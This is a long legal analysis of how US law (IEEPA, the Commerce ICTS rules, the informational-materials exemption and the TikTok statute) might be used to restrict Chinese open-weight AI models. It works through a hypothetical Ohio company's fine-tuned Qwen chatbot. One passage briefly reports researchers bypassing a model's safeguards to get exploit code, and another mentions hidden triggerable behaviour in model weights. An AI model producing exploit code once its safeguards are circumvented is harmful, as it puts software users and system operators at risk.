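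Executive Order 13873 also lets Commerce write rules for a class of technology, whoever supplies it. Commerce did this for connected vehicles. It asked for comments in March 2024, proposed a rule that September and published the final rule on 16 January 2025, effective 17 March. For passenger vehicles, the rule bans software with a Chinese or Russian link that runs external communications or automated driving from model year 2027, and communications hardware with such a link from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars containing such technology from model year 2027, even if they build them in the United States.

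The vehicle rule gives companies ways to obtain certainty that are not available in a Part 791 case. These include declarations of conformity, general and specific authorizations, advisory opinions and appeals, according to the contents list in Lexaris' *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. Companies had also asked for pre-clearance in ordinary cases, but Commerce put no licensing process in the 2024 rule. A product rule takes longer to write than an order, but it is better suited to a market where hundreds of firms have built on the same technology and need to know what is allowed.

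Connected vehicles are the only technology with its own rule in that list. In January 2025, Commerce had asked for comments on a similar rule for drones. The list has no rule on AI, and the AI measure officials were discussing in November came from elsewhere in the government. According to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the Treasury and the White House science office were considering making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, partly to avoid imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

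Commerce could collect the same information now. Under Part 791, it may order any person to describe a transaction under oath and produce related records. It could ask Hugging Face who downloaded K3 and ask Airbnb which models it runs. But the department may publish confidential answers only in a few circumstances, such as to prevent imminent harm after finding a risk, so the power is more useful for preparing a case than for embarrassing companies.

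### A downloaded Qwen model

Suppose a company in Ohio downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face. It fine-tunes the model on its customer-service records, hosts it on its own servers, and sells it to retailers as a chatbot. Alibaba receives no money or data. To prohibit any of this, Commerce would have to show that the facts meet each element of the rules.

The weights probably count as ICTS. The definition, as CustomsMobile reproduces it from the regulations, includes hardware, software and any "other product or service" whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate information electronically, and processing information is all a language model does. The Ohio company's lawyers could reply that a file of numbers contains no instructions and does nothing until separate software reads it, so it resembles a blueprint more than a program. Export law gives this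 argument some support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that weights look like "technology" under that law, a category separate from software. But the argument is weak under the ICTS rules, because Commerce did not copy that division into them and the definition covers any "other product". The internet-connected app category helps the government less, because it requires software that can send or receive data over the internet, which bare weights cannot do.

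The same essay called Executive Order 13873 a poor fit for limiting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the order was designed for imports. That objection doesn't apply to a model coming in from China. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) raises a broader one, arguing that no agency may restrict the publication of open weights without an explicit and unambiguous grant of authority. It based this view largely on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies. IEEPA is a much closer match because its text covers the import and use of foreign property. Still, Congress did not mention AI when it passed IEEPA in 1977, and it was Commerce that added AI to the list.

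The government has much the stronger textual argument that a free download is a "transaction", although ordinary readers would take the word to imply a sale. Some commenters wanted "dealing in" limited to financial transactions, but Commerce refused because suppliers sometimes give technology away, as with free antivirus services. Its definition of "dealing in" includes "receiving" and "acquiring", and its definition of importation includes electronic transmission. Commerce also rejected requests to exempt information in the public domain and to exclude research and testing from "use". Hugging Face's servers and the Ohio company may both be in the United States, so the download itself may never cross a border, but the rules also cover acquisition, installation and use, which don't require a border crossing.

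IEEPA lets the president regulate the "holding" of foreign property, but Executive Order 13873 and the rules cover only acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in and use. A researcher who leaves an old Qwen file on a disk is doing none of these things, although Commerce can still review the original download if it took place after 19 January 2021. The president would probably have to amend the order to forbid mere possession.

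The harder dispute is over property. IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest", which Commerce defines as an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect. It borrowed this definition from the Treasury's sanctions rules, and courts have applied it broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them, even though the charity held legal title.

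Alibaba's best-documented interest would be its licence. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which leaves the copyright with the licensor but lets anyone use, change and sell the work without paying, provided they preserve certain notices. *The AI Kill Switch*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes the related argument that companies adopting Chinese open-weight models bind themselves by contract. Commerce could say that a licensor with enforceable terms has an interest in every copy.

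The company would answer that it owns the copy on its disk. An Apache licence is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms, so Alibaba cannot demand the file back, charge for it or switch it off. Chinese law does not appear to provide that control either, since China's rules on AI services govern deployment within China and confer no power to recall copies held abroad, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The copyright is also doubtful, because American law protects only works with a human author and a training program set the weights' values. If there is no copyright, someone who downloads the weights from a mirror without accepting any terms may owe the developer nothing.

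When a commenter raised concerns about remote foreign interests, Commerce said that a tangential interest alone would not justify a review unless the technology also came from someone linked to a foreign adversary. A Chinese model always meets that condition, so the answer does not help the company. A court might still require a real and present interest, because the statute imposes that requirement and Commerce cannot waive it.

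The outcome could therefore differ by model. The government would have the weakest claim of a continuing foreign interest in DeepSeek's R1, whose MIT licence requires little more than a copyright notice. The claim would be strongest for K3, because its licence conditions extend to derived models and a cloud company paying Moonshot a share of its revenue could hardly deny that Moonshot has an interest.

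All of this assumes that IEEPA's informational-materials exemption, which covers a wide range of publications, does not put the weights entirely outside Commerce's authority.

### The fine-tuned version

Alibaba designed and developed the original weights, but the chatbot is the Ohio company's product. Commerce would argue that most of the chatbot's knowledge came from Alibaba and that fine-tuning only adjusted it. It could cite its Kaspersky ban, which extended to other companies' products containing Kaspersky software. It could also cite the 2024 rule's discussion, where it said it could review software that an American develops "in collaboration with" an adversary-controlled entity.

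Downloading a file from a public website is collaboration only in a weak sense, since Alibaba may not know that the Ohio company exists. The company could also point to the purpose section of the rules, under which a foreign person counts as the developer or supplier if it "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" the technology. Alibaba does none of these things after the download. Commerce would reply, probably correctly, that the quoted language adds ways to qualify as a supplier without narrowing the ordinary meaning of "developed".

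Part 791 has no threshold at which a derived model stops being foreign, but Commerce once wrote one for a different purpose. Its January 2025 AI export rules covered certain closed models but exempted open-weight ones, so it had to decide when a closed model built on open weights became a new model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the extra training had to exceed 25 percent of all the training operations or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules. Under the same test, the Ohio chatbot would still be Alibaba's model, because training on one company's service records adds only a tiny number of operations. Cursor's Composer 2 would easily pass the percentage test, since Cursor did about three quarters of the computing, but it would also have to meet the absolute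 minimum.

The vehicle rule suggests another answer. It exempts open-source software, defined as software whose human-readable source code is available in full for anyone to use, change and pass on. The exemption ends if a company modifies the software for proprietary purposes and doesn't share the result. Under a similar rule, the public Qwen file might be exempt while the Ohio company's private version would not be, even though Alibaba has less influence over the private version. But weights are not human-readable, so Commerce could decide that open-weight models don't meet the definition at all.

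The rules can also cover models with no Chinese company behind them. They treat any Chinese citizen, wherever they live, as a person under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction unless they are also a US citizen or permanent resident. Read literally, this makes a compressed copy of an American model foreign-adversary technology if a Chinese student in Berlin uploads it to Hugging Face. Commerce has said that employing Chinese nationals would not by itself trigger a review, and it would still have to find a risk. But a company checking where its models came from could not safely ignore the definition.

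### Finding an undue or unacceptable risk

For most of the companies involved, the risk finding would decide the case. The Ohio company would first argue that the reasons for acting against Kaspersky don't apply. Its servers send nothing to China, and Alibaba cannot alter or withdraw the model. The rules direct Commerce to consider whether other measures can reduce the risk, and hosting in the United States already removes much of it. Commerce would have to base its finding on risks in the weights themselves, such as hidden behaviour that an attacker could trigger or systematically insecure code, and it would need evidence that a court would accept.

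Distillation fits the test badly. If Moonshot copied Anthropic's model, the harm occurred when Moonshot trained K3, and an American retailer using K3 adds little to that harm beyond supporting Moonshot's reputation and perhaps its income. Officials could still invoke the category of "otherwise" unacceptable risks, and the rules list harm to the economy among the factors to weigh. Just Security calls the use of national security powers to protect a company's intellectual property a clear abuse. It recommends a complaint to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports. But it may be unable to block a download, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical things and not digital files sent electronically. Officials may turn to the ICTS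 rules instead because their definition of importation includes such files.

### The penalty on a free download

Anyone who takes part in a transaction that a Final Determination prohibits is liable for a civil penalty. The company need not know that it is breaking the order, although people who merely help others to break it must know. IEEPA sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation as the larger of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction:

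maximum penalty = max(F, 2V)

The maximum penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The inflation-adjusted amount was $377,700 as of January 2025. A free download has a transaction value of zero, so a company that downloads a model after a ban could owe up to $377,700. The price raises the maximum only above $188,850.

The penalty limit depends heavily on how Commerce counts violations. Acquiring, installing and using a model are each listed as transactions, so if Commerce treated them as three violations, the limit would be $1,133,100. The Ohio company's sales might count as well. If 40 retailers each pay $50,000 a year, every contract falls below the crossover point, so the fixed sum applies to each. The limit would then be 40 × $377,700, or about $15.1 million, on revenue of $2 million. A single contract worth $500,000 would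 have a limit of $1 million, twice its value. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The government might also dispute that V is zero. The Treasury's guidelines for its own IEEPA penalties let officials consider the market value of the goods or the benefit to the sanctioned party when no invoice or similar document shows a transaction's value. Alibaba gains almost nothing from one more download, but the market value of a good model might be millions of dollars. Commerce has not published an equivalent policy for free software under Part 791.

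The company's customers have a more immediate reason to worry, because the rules count an "end user" as a party to a transaction. A retailer may not even know that its chatbot is based on Qwen. Commerce exempted Kaspersky's existing users and would probably do the same here, but it would have to write the exemption into the order.

### The narrowest rule that would fit

A rule drafted to survive most of these objections would leave downloaded weights largely alone and regulate the developer's continuing connections to American users. It would name particular developers, so it would not cover the Chinese student's upload. It would bar those developers' own apps and APIs from serving critical infrastructure and from handling Americans' sensitive personal data. Part 791 already defines such data to include health records, precise location and biometric identifiers. The rule would also bar the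 developers from operating, updating or drawing user data from copies that run in the United States. Cloud companies could still sign revenue-sharing contracts if the audits revealed only totals to Moonshot.

A general authorization would let companies run their own copies or derived models without having to apply. The conditions could be technical and easy to check: the model runs on servers in the United States, it cannot open outside connections on its own, and the operator has reviewed any program code that came with the weights. Operators of critical infrastructure would also file a declaration naming the base model, similar to the declarations carmakers must file for their software. Many companies already keep inventories of their software components, which FTI Consulting's *Navigating ICTS Compliance Under Heightened Scrutiny* recommends for checking suppliers' foreign links. Commerce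 could also require an independent tester to examine the model first. Just Security has proposed testing as a condition of market access for all capable models, including American ones.

The rule would exempt research, personal use and hosting on public repositories. For models already in place, Commerce could copy the vehicle rule, which lets companies keep covered software made before 17 March 2026 if no one under Chinese or Russian control alters it afterwards. Copies of K3 already in use would then stay lawful as long as Moonshot did not alter them.

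Under this rule, the Ohio company could keep selling its chatbot to retailers but would have to file a declaration before selling it to a hospital. The government would rely mostly on contracts and data flows, where the foreign interest is clear and Kaspersky is a close precedent. But the rule would do nothing about distillation and little about hidden flaws in models outside critical infrastructure. It also wouldn't stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer customers. To do that, Commerce would have to prohibit the use of the weights themselves and show that a model running on American servers, with no connection to Alibaba, is still an unacceptable risk.

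## Limits on emergency powers and the exemption for informational materials

Under the ICTS rules, Commerce can do only what Congress authorized in IEEPA. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 because presidents had long used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to run sanctions in peacetime. Under IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then regulate or prohibit nearly anything a person under US jurisdiction does with property in which a foreigner has an interest, including acquiring, holding, using, importing or exporting it. A separate clause lets the president demand records and sworn reports about such dealings.

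The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* bars the president from using these emergency powers to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" personal communications that transfer nothing of value, donations to relieve suffering (with some qualifications), ordinary travel, or the import or export of "any information or informational materials". A company fighting a ban on Chinese weights would probably rely first on the last of these, the informational-materials exemption.

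Congress added the exemption in 1988, after US officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries and the Treasury had limited how Americans could pay for Cuban publications. People also call it the Berman Amendment, after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman. The original text listed publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilm, tapes and "other informational materials". In 1994 Congress widened the exemption by adding compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, putting the word "information" before "informational materials", and applying the exemption "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

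The exceptions withhold authority to "regulate or prohibit" exempt items, but the Act lists the power to investigate separately. Commerce could therefore argue that it may still question companies such as Airbnb about those items. Airbnb might reply that a burdensome demand for information is indirect regulation.

### The first TikTok orders

President Trump's August 2020 order against TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, relied on the national emergency declared in Executive Order 13873. Commerce then listed five kinds of transaction that would become illegal. From 27 September, app stores would be barred from distributing or updating the app. From 12 November, companies would be barred from hosting it, speeding up delivery of its content or carrying its traffic under direct contracts, and nobody would be allowed to use its code in software running in the United States. Commerce justified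 the bans by saying that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data through TikTok and spread propaganda on it.

TikTok sued in Washington, and some of its users sued in Pennsylvania in *Marland v. Trump*. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five bans in *Marland* on 30 October. Nichols extended his block to the other four bans on 7 December, in a second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) opinion.

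The government's main defence was that it had banned only economic transactions between businesses. It argued that it had not regulated imports or exports of information, and Commerce's notice had said that users could keep exchanging information. Nichols rejected this defence for two reasons. First, the exemption forbids indirect as well as direct regulation, and Commerce's memo showed that it wanted to reduce the number of American users to zero. Second, Congress had exempted informational materials "whether commercial or otherwise", and the word "commercial" would have no effect if the government could always regulate the businesses that carry them. He also thought the ban probably regulated personal communications.

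The government's first fallback argument relied on *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court let the Treasury restrict travel to Cuba although the restrictions made it harder for a dealer to buy Cuban posters. Nichols answered that the court in *Walsh* had accepted the restrictions because travel was too tangential to the poster trade, whereas TikTok exists mainly to share protected material. The government's second fallback argument was that the exemption does not protect content covered by the Espionage Act, and that some content on TikTok might be covered. Nichols called that "not plausible" for users' films, photos and art, according to Axios' *Unsealed opinion* (2020).

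Beetlestone looked mainly at the effect of the bans. According to ASIL Insights (2021), she reasoned that they would stop TikTok from working as a place to exchange informational materials, whatever they nominally covered. She accepted that a rule may lawfully have an incidental effect on such materials, but thought that cutting 100 million Americans off from the app went far beyond that.

Neither judge's ruling depended on doubting the security risk. The legal site Lawfare stressed that Nichols took the government's concerns about Chinese law seriously and decided only that IEEPA was the wrong legal tool. In December he added a second ground, that Commerce had probably violated administrative law by not considering workable alternatives to a ban, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. A judge in California blocked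 the parallel WeChat order mainly on First Amendment grounds.

These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, so they do not bind other courts. The government appealed, then dropped its appeals after President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, and no appeals court decided the question.

The rulings would still make it harder to defend a ban that targeted Hugging Face and the cloud companies instead of individual downloaders, because that ban, like the TikTok restrictions, would apply to transactions between businesses. But both judges were protecting the videos and messages that travelled through TikTok, and neither held that the app's code was informational material. When a company in Ohio runs Qwen on its own servers, no messages pass between Americans and foreigners. Only the weights came from abroad, so the company would have to show that they qualify as informational material.

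### Weights as published information and as working tools

The argument that open weights qualify for the exemption starts from its text, which includes the very broad phrase "any information." Developers publish weights for anyone to copy, much as they publish the research papers that usually come with them. People can't read weights by eye, but the same is true of CD-ROMs, which Congress named in the exemption in 1994, when people commonly used them to distribute software.

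Export law probably treats weights as "technology". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the law defines this term as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights are the cleanest fit for export controls. If the government calls weights technology, it comes close to admitting that they are information. Congress also withdrew the exemption's protection from certain export-controlled material, which it would hardly have needed to do if the exemption had never covered technical material.

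The opposing argument is that people use weights to perform tasks, whereas they read, watch or listen to most of the things on the statutory list. A company loads Qwen onto a server to answer customers or write code, and its staff never look at the weights. On this view, weights resemble Kaspersky's antivirus software more than a film. If every published file that performs a task were informational material, the president could not use IEEPA to keep out a free program that a hostile intelligence service had written to damage power stations. A judge would look hard for a reading that avoided this result.

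The challengers have the stronger argument from the exemption's text, but the government has the stronger argument about consequences. Federal agencies have tried to limit the exemption in two ways, which have opposite implications for AI.

The Treasury has long held that the exemption covers only materials "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted this limit and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software and technical help to Iranian companies. In a January 2025 IEEPA rule on sales of Americans' bulk personal data, the Justice Department instead limited the exemption to "expressive material" and excluded data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive".

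| What comes from abroad | Complete before the transaction? (Treasury) | Expressive and not functional? (Justice Department) |
|---|---|---|
| A film on a disc | Yes | Yes |
| Published weights | Yes | Probably not |
| A hosted chatbot's answers | No, the model writes them on request | Mostly yes |
| The developer's continuing technical support | No | No |

Under the Treasury's test, the exemption is more likely to cover a download of Qwen than a conversation with DeepSeek's app, but the reverse is true under the Justice Department's test. The *Amirnazmi* court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, as judges then had to if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a judge today would decide what "information" means without having to defer to either department.

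Commerce drew a similar line in its Kaspersky ban, exempting services such as threat reports and security training that it described as "purely informational or educational". By that standard, it would probably exempt a model's research paper but not its weights. The ICTS rules have no exemption for public-domain information that a downloader could rely on, but Commerce cannot remove a statutory limit by leaving it out of a regulation.

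Even if weights are informational material, the exemption protects only importing and exporting. The government could argue that it was regulating what an Ohio company does with a file already in Ohio. The company would reply that a ban on every use of a foreign work is an indirect ban on importing it, since people import models to use them. This reply has some support, because one of the bans that Nichols blocked concerned the use of TikTok's code inside American software. A narrower rule, such as one forbidding hospitals to use Chinese models in patient care, would be easier to defend because people could still obtain and study the weights.

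A signed contract would not necessarily remove the protection, because the exemption covers commercial trade. A federal appeals court held in *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003) that the exemption protected an American's purchase of rights in Iranian films despite the embargo on Iran. Moonshot could compare its K3 licence to a film distribution deal. The comparison fails for continuing services such as support or audits, because they are not materials.

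### If weights became export-controlled

Since 1994, the exemption has not covered exports that were "otherwise controlled" under the national security provisions of the old Export Administration Act, or under its foreign policy provisions where those controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism. It also does not cover exports that involve acts prohibited by the espionage chapter of the criminal code.

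Putting weights on the export control list would make little difference to a ban on Chinese models. It could stop an American lab from sending weights abroad, but Kimi K3 is an import, and the exemption's export-control condition applies only to exports. The 1988 wording would have served the government better, because it protected materials "not otherwise controlled for export", and on a natural reading that condition applied to imports as well. Congress limited the condition to exports when it rewrote the clause in 1994.

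The carve-out also has a drafting problem, because it cites two sections that Congress repealed in 2018, when it replaced the old law with the Export Control Reform Act. The Supreme Court explained in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) that a reference to a numbered section normally adopts that section's text as it stood when Congress made the reference. The government would therefore have to persuade a court that a new control on weights, under a different statute, counts as a control under the repealed sections. It probably could, since the 2018 law serves the same purpose, but an exporter would have a respectable argument that the new control does not count.

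Commerce's export regulations do not apply to software that its owner has made freely available to the public, an exclusion that Harvard Law Review compares to the informational-materials exemption. Weights on Hugging Face seem to qualify for this exclusion, and the rescinded AI export rules of 2025 also exempted them. Before Commerce sets a lasting control on an emerging technology, it must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025) uses DeepSeek as a case study in how little export controls on AI software achieve. The case for a control is even weaker when the model is Chinese and copies are already abroad.

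### The Claude directive and the Legion lawsuit

The first litigant to invoke the informational materials exemption for AI was an American company challenging restrictions on American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Its licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

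Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that every model it had tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but if it was right, the government had blocked an American model for something a Chinese one could also do.

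Lutnick relied on export law instead of IEEPA. He cited the Export Control Reform Act's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both were hard to apply to the whole order. An Anthropic employee who handles the weights may well receive controlled technology, but an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without ever receiving the weights. Commerce had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

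Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web, and invoked the informational-materials exemption.

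That argument had a weakness: the exemption limits only IEEPA, and the Export Control Reform Act has no similar exemption. The argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on IEEPA to defend the directive. It also concerned a hosted service, so if a court had accepted it, the answers that DeepSeek's servers send to American users would have had a strong claim to the same protection. The app that delivers those answers is the part of DeepSeek that officials find easiest to restrict.

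The directive lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 on 26 June, after Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had promised, among other things, to find and deal with security problems proactively. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and access returned on 1 July.

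By then the order Legion wanted the judge to vacate no longer existed. Courts usually dismiss a suit when nothing remains to decide, although they sometimes let one continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption covers an AI model.

### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used the Act to impose sweeping tariffs in 2025, and two small educational-toy companies that manufacture mostly in Asia sued. They won a preliminary injunction in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). The Supreme Court held that the companies had sued in the wrong court and decided the tariff question in a companion case.

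The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which Chief Justice John Roberts wrote "cannot bear such weight". He reasoned that regulating something does not ordinarily include taxing it, that Congress names tariffs and duties when it means to authorize them, and that no earlier president had read the Act to authorize tariffs.

The Supreme Court's ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs would not defeat a ban on Chinese models, because the Act expressly lets the president "prohibit" imports and use. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in dissent that the president could now block all trade with a country but not charge a one-dollar tariff on it. Under the ruling, the government could not use the Act to make Kimi K3 expensive rather than illegal by taxing the share of revenue that American cloud companies might pay to Moonshot.

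Opponents of a ban would also cite Roberts's use of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency or president needs clear authority from Congress to take an action of great economic and political importance. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on that point. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, and Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs. An argument that AI is too important to regulate under a 1977 statute that never mentions it might therefore attract only three votes.

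The government continues to claim broad power under IEEPA. In March 2026 it defended sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations investigator, against a suit by her husband and daughter. In *Defendants' Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers wrote that IEEPA gives the president "expansive authority" over international transactions, and argued that the family's claim under the informational-materials exemption would probably fail.

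A company defending its copy of Qwen would have one advantage over the importers in the tariff case, who had to argue from what Congress had left out of the Act. The company could rely on the Act's express exemption for informational materials. If a court read "any information" as literally as the majority read "regulate", officials would need a new statute to ban the download itself.

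## Writing a statute on the model of the TikTok law

The legal limits that might protect an Ohio company running Qwen apply to the president. The informational-materials exemption restricts only the president's actions under IEEPA, so it would not apply to a new statute with its own prohibition. Congress could also keep using IEEPA and amend the exemption to exclude model weights, as it once did for some export-controlled material. Either way, judges would no longer have to decide whether Alibaba keeps an interest in a file on someone else's disk, or whether IEEPA, a 1977 law, covers AI.

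Congress would rely on its constitutional power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) places the TikTok law squarely within that power. The power would easily cover a contract with Moonshot, and probably also a free download that a company builds into a product. The statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

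Congress wrote the TikTok law to fill a gap. *House Report 118-417* noted that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for over a century, but that no law dealt with an adversary country's control over a company running an app. The chairmen who investigated Chinese models see a similar need to act early. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled that a congressional committee had warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, that small and rural carriers kept buying it, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Replacing a model is usually cheaper than replacing radios on a tower, but it is harder to find out who is using a model.

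### How the 2024 law works

President Biden signed the TikTok law on 24 April 2024 as part of a larger act. It appears in the US Code as a note under a separate measure on data brokers, U.S. Congress' *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024). The TikTok law restricts any "foreign adversary controlled application", which must be a website, a desktop or mobile app, or an augmented-reality or similar immersive app.

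An app can fall under the law in two ways. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the text, along with their subsidiaries, successors and affiliates, so the government didn't have to prove anything further about them. The president can add other apps if a foreign adversary controls the "covered company" that operates them and the president determines that the company poses a significant threat to national security. The president must first publish a notice and then, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report. The report must describe the specific danger, list the assets the company would have to sell and include a classified annex.

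The broad definition of foreign-adversary control covers any company with its headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country. It also covers any company that people or companies based in such a country direct, or in which they hold a combined stake of at least 20 percent. An American start-up would therefore be covered if Tencent and Alibaba together owned a fifth of it.

The definition of a covered company is much narrower. The company's app must let people create accounts to generate, share and view text, images, video or similar content, and must let users see what others post. It must also have had more than one million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the determination. The text does not expressly limit this count to users in the United States.

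The TikTok law excludes companies that operate an app whose main purpose is to let users post product, business or travel reviews. Read literally, this would exclude a company with a huge social network if it also ran a small review site. The Supreme Court did not have to resolve the point in TikTok's case because the exclusion does not apply to companies that Congress named.

The prohibition applies to the app's American suppliers. App stores may not distribute or update the app for users in the United States, and hosting companies may not provide services that let others do so. The definition of hosting includes file hosting, cloud hosting and domain-name servers. The law bars the attorney general from enforcing it against individual users, who may keep the app on their phones. Before the ban begins, the app's owner must give users a copy of their data on request.

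The TikTok law's ban takes effect 270 days after enactment for ByteDance, and 270 days after the president's determination for any other company. The president must report to Congress at least 30 days before making that determination, so a newly targeted company would have at least 300 days between the report and the ban. That is longer than a typical case under the ICTS rules, but the ban would cover the app whichever model ran behind it, so a new model release would not make the ban obsolete.

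A company can avoid the ban by selling the app in a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine, after consulting other agencies, that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control. The sale must also rule out any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The president may delay the ban once, for up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a buyer is making significant progress and that binding agreements are in place.

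The penalty for an app store or host depends on how many people in the United States it helped to reach the app:

maximum penalty = $5,000 × number of US users who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation

TikTok had 170 million US users, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), which upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge. A company responsible for access by all of them would face a maximum penalty of $850 billion, at $5,000 per user. The same formula gives small maximums for business software. If the Ohio company sold its chatbot to 40 retailers and each counted as one user, the maximum would be $200,000, compared with about $15.1 million under IEEPA. The government could argue that every shopper who used the chatbot counts as a user, which would greatly raise the maximum.

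Under the TikTok law, only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit can hear challenges. Opponents had 165 days, until 6 October 2024, to challenge the law itself, and have 90 days to challenge a later determination. A statute on this model would give a company such as DeepSeek the same 90 days to challenge a determination. One court would decide the whole case, whereas three ruled on the 2020 TikTok and WeChat orders.

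### Applying the definitions to Chinese models

DeepSeek's chat app seems to meet the law's foreign-control and size tests, since the company has its headquarters in China and the app almost certainly has more than a million users. But it may not meet the content tests, which Congress designed for social media, because a chatbot user mostly sees their own questions and the model's answers. If the app let people publish a conversation through a link, as several chatbots do, the government could argue that users were sharing content with one another. DeepSeek could then remove the feature before the determination and probably escape the law.

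Congress could avoid this problem by amending the law to name DeepSeek, since the content and user tests apply only to companies that the president adds. The ban would still be incomplete, because it covers hosting services that a company performs within the United States, and DeepSeek's servers are in China. Apple and Google would have to remove the app from their American stores, but anyone could still use DeepSeek's website in a browser unless the site depended on an American supplier.

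A Chinese model on an American cloud falls outside the TikTok law. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. Airbnb operates both, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, does not control Airbnb. A cloud company would probably remain outside the law even if it shared revenue with Moonshot. The law covers indirect operation, but its examples are parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, and paying a license fee does not put Amazon under Moonshot's direction. An American-hosted copy that sends nothing to the model's developer already resembles what a qualified divestiture is supposed to achieve.

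The TikTok law covers websites and apps, so it does not directly cover a weights file on Hugging Face. The government's best argument would start from a ban on the DeepSeek app. Marketplaces may not distribute a banned app's source code, and the law defines source code to include "nonviewable" characters and "functional content". Officials could argue that the weights running the app are part of its source code and that Hugging Face is a marketplace for it. Hugging Face would answer that the definition covers only the contents of a software application, and that its customers download the weights to run a model themselves, not to reach DeepSeek's app. Hugging Face has the better argument, but potential penalties of $5,000 per user might make it cautious.

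A statute intended to cover weights would have to depend on who trained a model instead of who operates an app, and Congress would have to decide how far to extend that test to derived models. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contains a possible definition of derived models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that section 1651, which concerns only the Defense Department's use of Chinese models, covers models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model, including through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

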